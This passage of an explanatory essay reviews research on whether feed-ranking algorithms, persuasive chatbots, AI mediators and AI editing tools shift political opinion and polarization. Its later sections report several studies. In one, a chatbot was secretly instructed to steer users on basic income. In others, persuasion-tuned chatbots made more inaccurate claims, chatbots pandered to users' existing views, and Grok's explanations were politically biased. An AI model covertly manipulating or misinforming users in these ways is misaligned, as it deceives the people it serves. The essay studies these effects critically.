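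The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group. The table shows the effects in points on 0-to-100 scales.

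| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The opposite results in the two experiments are good evidence that the posts themselves caused the change. Participants are also unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure in the table runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or twice the estimate.

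Adding 11 posts a day had about as much effect as removing nearly all of a much larger number. The first few hostile posts may do most of the harm, or the added posts may have been more persuasive because they always took the participant's side. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that a company should not assume doubling the change in exposure will double the change in attitudes.

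The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment. They found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reshared posts. They excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because politics made up less than 5% of those people's feeds, so the effect across all X users would probably be smaller.

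### Five ranking methods on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects would last for months and extend beyond X. Its researchers chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person stayed with one method or in a control group throughout.

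The main outcome was an index of affective polarization that combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people were having friends from each party. A separate index of user experience covered meaningful connections, useful learning, and content that affected people badly or seemed bad for the world. The table gives effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that had less than a 5% chance of arising if the method had no effect.

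| Method | Change to the feed | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064* |
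| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Across all five methods, the thermometer gap fell by 1.48 degrees from an average of about 40, a reduction of less than 4%. The researchers compare this with the gap's long-term rise in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the fall would undo roughly two and a half years of that rise.

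Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, but the differences between methods were too small for the experiment to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that Diverse Approval is less effective than the others.

Promoting constructive posts seemed to reduce hostility more when the algorithm also demoted hostile ones, which fits the results of Piccardi and colleagues. But Add News, the other method with a significant effect, did just as well without demoting anything. It was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but had no significant effect on that.

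Participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Their estimate for support for violence was precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 0.015 standard deviations. A feed can therefore make people a little warmer towards their opponents without noticeably reducing their support for violence against them.

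The worse ratings for user experience came mainly from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow. Whether less hostility justifies a worse user experience is a separate moral question.

### Time on each platform

A company would also want to know whether people used its platform less. The next table shows the change in minutes per day, again with asterisks for results significant at the 5% level.

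| Method | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Overall, the paper reports falls of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. These figures almost exactly match the results for the two Uprank methods, although the paper presents them as an average of all five methods. A simple average of the five gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. The overall figures probably match the Uprank results because the statistical model compares people whose treatment began on the same date, and the researchers gave most of the control group the Uprank start date.

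Even so, four of the five methods increased estimated time on X, two of them significantly. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, says that nobody knows why X differed from the other two platforms. The results show that a company can reduce hostility without losing its users' attention. Facebook would have more reason to hesitate, because a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7% of the time participants spent there on their computers.

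### How reliable is the small effect?

The fall in polarization is statistically significant only for the combined index. Neither the thermometer gap nor the question about friends reached the usual 5% threshold on its own. The separate estimates for feelings about each party also fell short of it, but they suggest that people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. Around half of the improvement may therefore come from people liking their own party less.

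The number of outcomes also matters. In the study's preregistration, a public plan filed before the feeds changed, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, listed ten primary outcomes. If the new feeds had no effect on anything and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A common, strict correction for testing several outcomes divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, which makes it 0.5% here. The published estimate and its margin of error imply a p-value of about 2% for polarization, which misses this threshold, and about 0.2% for user experience, which meets it. By that standard, the experiment gives stronger evidence that the feeds annoyed people than that they reduced hostility.

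The correction may be too strict here. Four of the five methods were designed to reduce polarization, and the researchers had committed in advance to combining the results of all five, so they did not pick this result after seeing the data. All five estimates also pointed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared every method with the same control group. If that group happened to become more hostile for some other reason, all five methods would look better.

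Many participants also dropped out. The researchers planned to recruit about 15,000 people and keep up to 12,000 until the end. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People in the treatment and control groups completed the later surveys at almost the same rate, which makes bias less likely but does not rule it out, because different kinds of people could have left each group. If the new feeds drove away the most hostile partisans while a random mix of people left the control group, the treatment would look more effective than it was. The researchers limited this problem by measuring how each person's answers changed over time, and found no sign that the treatment altered who responded.

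The experiment ran for six months, but the surveys covered a shorter period. The last survey was in mid-January, about four months after the two Uprank methods began and about three months after the others did. An earlier survey, just before the election, came only one or two weeks after three of the methods had started on Facebook. The main estimate combines both surveys, so it does not show whether the effect changed over time.

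Other features of the experiment probably made the effect look smaller than it would be on a real platform. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Just over half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the extension probably didn't change most of what they saw there.

### How a tiny average shift could matter

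A change that nobody would notice in one person can affect many people at the extremes of a large population. Suppose that 100 million people use a platform and that their hostility follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 2.28% of them, or 2,275,000 people, are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone becomes less hostile by 0.027 standard deviations, a person must have started at least 2.027 above the old average to remain in that group. The number who leave it is

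100,000,000 × [P(Z > 2) − P(Z > 2.027)] ≈ 142,000

where Z is a person's distance from the original average in standard deviations. An average change of less than 3% of a standard deviation would thus shrink the most hostile group by about 6%. The population in the example is not unrealistic, since Nyhan and colleagues report that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020.

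The figure of 142,000 depends heavily on the estimated average shift. The 95% confidence interval for that shift runs from about 0.004 to 0.05 standard deviations, which would move roughly 20,000 to 260,000 people out of the group.

It also depends on the shape of the distribution, and the thermometer gap does not follow a bell curve. The average gap in the experiment was 40.44 degrees and the standard deviation was 35.07, so the cutoff for the extreme group, two standard deviations above the average, would be 110.58 degrees. The largest possible gap is 100, for someone who rates their own party at 100 and the other at 0, so nobody could be in the extreme group to begin with.

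The assumption that everyone moves by the same amount matters even more. If only one user in ten responded to the new feed, and each of them moved by 0.27 standard deviations, the average would still fall by 0.027. If those users all started near the middle, the number of extremely hostile people would not change. If they were the most hostile tenth of the population, about 1.1 million people would leave the extreme group. Both outcomes are consistent with the published average, so a company that cares about extreme hostility would have to measure it directly.

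### Short treatments and permanent feeds

Other ways of reducing hostility have larger effects, at least for a while. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) reviewed 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect faded within two weeks. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood also ran two large experiments on whether combining or repeating treatments would help. *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) quotes their conclusion that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution for reducing societal-level conflict".

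The best argument for taking an effect of 1.5 degrees seriously is that a change to a feed would reach everyone who used it, for as long as the company kept the change. By comparison, if a million people in a population of 100 million took part in a treatment of average effect, the population's average would improve by 0.054 points and then drift back.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge describes the effects of a new algorithm as "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment doesn't establish either claim, because the researchers did not survey people after their feeds returned to normal, and their main estimate does not show a trend. If the effects of a feed fade as quickly as those of other treatments, a new algorithm would have to keep renewing them. For example, suppose each week of the new feed reduces the gap by 0.75 degrees and half of the accumulated effect fades every week.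 The total reduction would level off at 1.5 degrees, however long the company kept the algorithm.

*Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports the review's conclusion that lasting change has to come from elsewhere. According to the review, genuine dialogue is still the most effective tool, though hard to expand, and societies must also address the behaviour of political leaders and the incentives that encourage conflict. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* counters that a ranking algorithm is itself one of those incentives, because it determines which politicians and journalists get attention. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how people who post would respond to a new algorithm. An experiment that changes feeds for a few thousand scattered users can't show this, because a politician with a million followers has no reason to write differently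 for them.

### What deployment could add or undo

If a company changed everyone's feed, the effect could be larger for several reasons. People who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds as well. Politicians and publishers might adopt a more constructive tone if it won them more readers. The change would also reach phones, where most people use social media, though the extra exposure may add little. Participants in the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, about five times as long as participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* spent on all three platforms, and the effect was still only around 2 degrees.

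Users could also respond in ways that cancel the benefit. Those who found the new feed less rewarding might switch to a chronological one or look for hostile content elsewhere. The most partisan users, whose hostility a company would most want to reduce, would have the strongest reason to do so. Writers could also learn which posts the classifier promotes. The researchers had planned to promote "nuance" but dropped that classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a large platform had used it, writers seeking a wider audience would have learned to write longer posts.

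As Milli and colleagues point out, experiments on individual users miss changes in what people post. A company could study these changes by giving a new algorithm to whole communities of connected users, including those who write most of the posts, and comparing them with similar communities that kept the old feed. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's researchers are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer redesigned feeds to users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Because users will choose these feeds themselves, those who pick a less hostile feed may already be less hostile than other users.

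## Do chatbots and AI mediators move opinion across a population?

A chatbot writes its own arguments, whereas a feed can only select posts that people have written. Other AI tools draft statements for groups that disagree, or polish and explain posts on a social network. In one experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert steering in everyday use. AI mediators have helped small groups converge. A mathematical model suggests that biased editing could shift opinion across a whole network, but the study did not test this on real users.

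### One persuasive conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to it remained a month later.

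Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that covers this study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that support for the candidates shifted by an average of 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. This shift is much smaller than those on policy issues, but larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. Scientific American reported stronger effects among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

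The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. So if both campaigns' chatbots reached the other side's voters equally often, average opinion might hardly change while the two camps moved closer together. If only one campaign had such a chatbot, average opinion would move too.

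Later studies extended these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

### Persuasion and accuracy

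Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They used an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Mixed |
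| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-source chatbots) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open-source chatbots) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 | Not reported |

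Personal information made little difference, although fears about AI persuasion often centre on it. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a chatbot made, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, with six or seven of them (30%) inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

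The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A company that trained a chatbot to move opinion towards a target could therefore misinform its users without meaning to. The errors may also favour one side. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that in all three countries, the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates.

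Smaller organizations could also build chatbots that shift opinion. Picking the most persuasive reply raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics, and those in Lin and colleagues' study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the treatment began.

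For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

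| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 (not significant) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, still around four times the covert effect.

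Participants encountered few covert arguments. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. This happened even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, chose a subject with many natural openings, and added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after the first five weeks.

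The rarity of covert arguments does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the treatment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also brief, as sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

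A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version made participants slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment.

The total effect on a population is the effect on each person multiplied by the number of people reached. The effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034) is about 9% of the effect of a single open conversation (0.36), so a company could match it by drawing one user in eleven into such a conversation. That may be hard to arrange. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. Political campaigns face a similar limit. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*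 (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that put the cost of persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, but found the traditional methods easier to expand.

The experiment covered one issue on which few people have firm views, so covert persuasion might have even less effect on opinions about abortion or a presidential race. But the researchers only changed the assistant's instructions, and a company might get a larger effect by also training the model to be more persuasive. Even an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close election.

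### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to win arguments, but their answers may still have a political direction. Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times in March 2026 that this direction is towards moderation (*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*). He used survey data on Americans' political beliefs to test how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics. On average, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved users towards the centre-left, while xAI's Grok moved them towards the centre-right. All of them drew people at both extremes towards the middle and towards expert opinion. This result supports the writer Dan Williams's argument that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

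James Rosen-Birch explains in a critique for UnHerd (2026) that the users in this analysis were language models. Burn-Murdoch had them discuss politics with each chatbot, then calculated their final opinions by giving 80% of the weight to their starting position and 20% to the chatbot's reply. Burn-Murdoch cited the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in support, but those tested chatbots instructed to persuade and did not establish a general 20% shift.

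The averaging rule also limits what the analysis can find. Suppose a user starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the chatbot's reply is at 0.7. The user ends at

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86

The rule makes simulated users more moderate whenever the chatbot's reply is more moderate than they are. A real person might take a mild reply as confirmation and become more certain, or distrust the chatbot and ignore it. Simulated users also cannot show how often real people ask chatbots about politics, whether they remember the answer a week later, or whether they switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

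In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with different politics and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and did so most for users with extreme views.

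This audit also used simulated users, but to measure what the chatbots wrote. They are better suited to that than to showing what people would come to believe, which is how Burn-Murdoch used them, because measuring the chatbots' replies requires only realistic messages.

Both findings could be true. Suppose a chatbot gives a reply at 0.7 to a user at 0.9, and a reply at 0.3 to a user at 0.1. The replies are very different, as Bisbee and colleagues found, yet each is more moderate than the user who received it, as Burn-Murdoch found. Whether the population becomes less divided depends on how real people respond and what they would have read otherwise.

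In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, either about a set of policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts.

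About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the gap was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

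These were single conversations, so they do not show what years of use would do, but they count against the idea that ordinary chatbots reliably depolarize people. A chatbot designed to depolarize may do better. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that represented one of the parties and defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or agreeing with one from the other. The paper reports that these conversations reduced polarization.

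### The Habermas Machine

A mediator has a different task, because it works with several people's opinions at once. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and rational discussion. It works in five steps:

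1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. Members criticize the winning statement, the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the group chooses between the results.

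The voting rule, the Schulze method, selects any draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, it would choose answer A, which 60 ranked first and the other 40 ranked last, over the compromise B. The first statement can therefore favour the majority, so the members' criticisms are an important protection for the minority. Tessler and colleagues found that successful revised statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

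Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many changed their opinions, and groups tended to move towards a shared position. The researchers replicated these findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

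*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews related systems that automate more of the process. In one project, *Generative Social Choice*, GPT-4 wrote new statements that it predicted would win more support than any the participants had proposed. Of the people shown the statements assigned to them, 84% said theirs captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Other researchers have trained models to predict an individual's political preferences and take that person's place in a collective decision.

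AI can also mediate discussion on social media by summarizing it. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that added AI summaries to discussions on simulated platforms. People who saw the summaries wrote better comments but participated less.

### Agreement without deliberation

Lazar and Manuali doubt that these systems serve democracy even when they produce agreement. They distinguish parts of the democratic process that are useful for their results from parts that are valuable in themselves. A system that summarizes 100,000 responses to a government consultation saves labour. But if it matters that citizens explain themselves to one another and answer each other's objections, a machine that writes a statement for them removes some of the value of the process. Lazar and Manuali argue against automating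 such parts of democracy, and against replacing fair and transparent procedures for reconciling competing interests. They are more hopeful about using language models in informal public debate, for example to help people find information.

Users of the Habermas Machine, for example, write to the system and respond to its drafts, so one member can endorse the final statement without answering another's argument. The statement may also gain support by being vague. Two people who disagree about raising the minimum wage could both accept that "pay should allow a decent life without forcing small firms to close", but a government could not tell from their agreement whether to raise the minimum wage.

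A defender of AI mediation could reply that human mediators also write compromise statements, and that group members still decide whether to accept the machine's version. Participants also changed their opinions on the questions themselves, which vague wording alone would not explain. And confident speakers can dominate a face-to-face discussion, while the machine receives a written opinion from everyone.

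Experiments could partly show how much is lost without discussion. The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the parties and the chatbot conversations did not, which suggests that meeting opponents may matter. But the polls also included balanced reading material and experts, and they took far longer than the ten-minute chatbot conversations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of talking to other people. A fairer test would give similar groups the same material and time, have some groups talk among themselves and others use a chatbot, and ask everyone months later what they believe and how they regard the other side.

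*AI and democratic publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation and randomly selected assemblies, and should pay more attention to the lasting groups through which citizens act together. On this view, even an excellent discussion among strangers would leave most of democratic life unchanged. It also wouldn't change most people's opinions, because most people don't take part. An assembly can advise a government on behalf of millions of people, but that aggregates public opinion instead of changing it.

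### Editing what people write

An AI system that edits people's posts can influence readers who never use it. In the tests described earlier, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models shifted the opinions expressed in posts even when told to preserve the writer's meaning. The researchers counted only edits that kept the writer on the same side of the question, because users would probably reject a version that contradicted them. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts on six topics, including feminism and climate change, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism.

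Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what would happen if such edits spread through a network. They adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their innate opinion with the opinions they hear, by having an AI system alter each opinion before others read it. If x is someone's actual opinion, the version that others see is

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the system's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is how much of the original survives. At m = 1 the system changes nothing, and at m = 0 every post expresses the opinion ν. Suppose that m is 0.8, ν is 0.6, and the population's average innate opinion is 0.45. A single round of editing changes the average expressed opinion by

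(1 − m)(ν − 0.45) = 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03

Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. To find the long-run effect, assume that everyone has the same stubbornness, λ, and that each person gives out as much influence in total as they receive. Without the AI system, the population's average would then stay at its innate value, s. With the system, it settles at the value x̄ that satisfies

x̄ = λs + (1 − λ)[m x̄ + (1 − m)ν]

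Collecting the terms in x̄ and subtracting s from both sides gives

x̄ − s = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − s)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − s), is the one-off bias, so the fraction in front of it is the amplification factor. If λ is 0.3, the factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 1.59, so the one-off bias of 0.03 becomes a shift of about 0.048, and the average rises from 0.45 to almost 0.50.

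The shift grows because people respond to edited posts and write new ones that the system edits again. In the first round, the average rises by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021. Each later increase is 56% of the previous one, because people pass on 70% of what they hear and the system preserves 80% of that. The increases add up to 0.021 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.048.

Amplification occurs only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which makes the factor exceed 1. The next table illustrates this for the same neutral point and average innate opinion.

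| Stubbornness (λ) | Share of the original preserved (m) | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 3.21 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 1.59 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.030 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.0075 | 2.09 | 0.016 |

A stubborn population dampens the bias. In the last row, lighter editing has a larger amplification factor but a smaller total effect, so the factor alone does not indicate how far opinion will move.

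Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, in which a fraction of users had Gemma 3 edit all their posts on a topic. They based the edits on the model's changes to human posts instead of the simple formula. With 60% of users using the model, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the smaller side.

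The model simulated opinions and influence on a real network. It assumes that people accept the edits and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to a sincere one, but readers who recognize a chatbot's style may discount the post. People's stubbornness about political opinions may also be much higher than 0.3, in which case the network would reduce the bias.

### Grok's explanations of posts

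AI tools can also affect how people interpret a post after it is published. On X, users can click "Explain this post" to get background from Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature from X's published instructions and tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They requested an explanation of each post five times, and Grok returned three claims each time, for a total of 1,170. They used another language model, GPT-5.4, to classify each claim.

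For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval, 9 to 38 points).

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The difference between the two kinds of posts stopped being statistically significant only when they removed the guideline for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to express unpopular opinions.) Another guideline, simply to provide context, made the claims more neutral.

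The audit showed that one sentence in a system's instructions can change the political balance of its output. It used posts from 2016 on a single topic and did not test whether the explanations changed any reader's mind.

### Intended and unintended steering

The guideline did not mention abortion. X chose the words, but the audit cannot show whether anyone at the company wanted a pro-life bias or knew about it. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment is a clearer case of intended steering, because its instructions named the issue and which side to argue. The biases in edited posts seem unintended. Models from different developers had similar biases, which Tsirtsis and colleagues think may come from training on much the same text.

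A company's intention affects how far it is to blame, but not how far opinion moves. Intention can also change. If a company learns from an audit that its editing tool favours one side and leaves the tool as it is, it has chosen to keep the bias. It also has the means to correct or increase that bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the models' instructions, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

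Editing could also avoid the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues encountered. Their assistant could bring up basic income only in conversations where it would not seem out of place, whereas an editing tool is used when somebody has already decided to post about politics. Its influence may also be harder to notice, because readers see only the finished post. But this works only if people use the tool, and LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature after more than two years.

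Outsiders can detect both kinds of steering by examining what a system writes. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether their answers become more political. Such an audit would also have to test editing and explaining, because a model's direct answers do not reliably predict how it will change someone else's words.

### Many users and a few models

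People have always picked up opinions from biased sources, but many different biases tend to cancel out. Suppose someone reads posts by 100 acquaintances, each of whom typically misstates an issue by 0.05 in a random direction. The average error will usually be about 0.005. If one model edits all 100 posts and shifts each by 0.05 in the same direction, the average error is 0.05. Using several models would help little if they all leaned the same way.

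Editing could also narrow the range of opinion. Suppose two groups of equal size have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.7 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and each gets 10% of its influence from the other. Their opinions settle at 0.28 and 0.62 without AI, and at 0.36 and 0.63 with the editing system from the earlier example. The gap shrinks by a fifth, mostly because the group further from the system's neutral point moves towards it. A company that measured only the gap would record a reduction in polarization, even though a bias in its own software caused it.

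This narrowing follows from the assumption that the system pulls every opinion towards one point. Real edits may push some users' opinions away from that point. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a model that turns a mild remark about AI in schools into an enthusiastic endorsement. If a model strengthened whatever position each writer held, the two groups would sound further apart than they were.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Heseltine and colleagues found that participants' comments became more similar to the AI summaries they had just read, so AI can narrow how people express themselves. But people can use the same phrases to defend different positions. In *DeliberationBench*, the six models had very similar effects on participants' opinions, yet the spread of those opinions did not shrink.

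The number of models people use does not reliably predict how varied their opinions will be. A single chatbot could keep a population divided by adapting to each user's politics. Opinions could also converge among people who use ten different chatbots, if all ten have the same bias. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to track opinions for months or years, and compare how they spread out or converge among people who rely on AI and among similar people who do not.

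## Is less polarization the right target?

In experiments on feeds and chatbots, researchers usually count warmer feelings towards the other party as an improvement. The main argument for this goal is that hostility between political camps may endanger democracy. Democracies with severe hostile division have often declined, but in American experiments, warmer feelings have done little to strengthen people's support for democratic rules. Some also object to the goal on principle, because movements against injustice often make a society more hostile before they succeed.

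### How hostile division can harm a democracy

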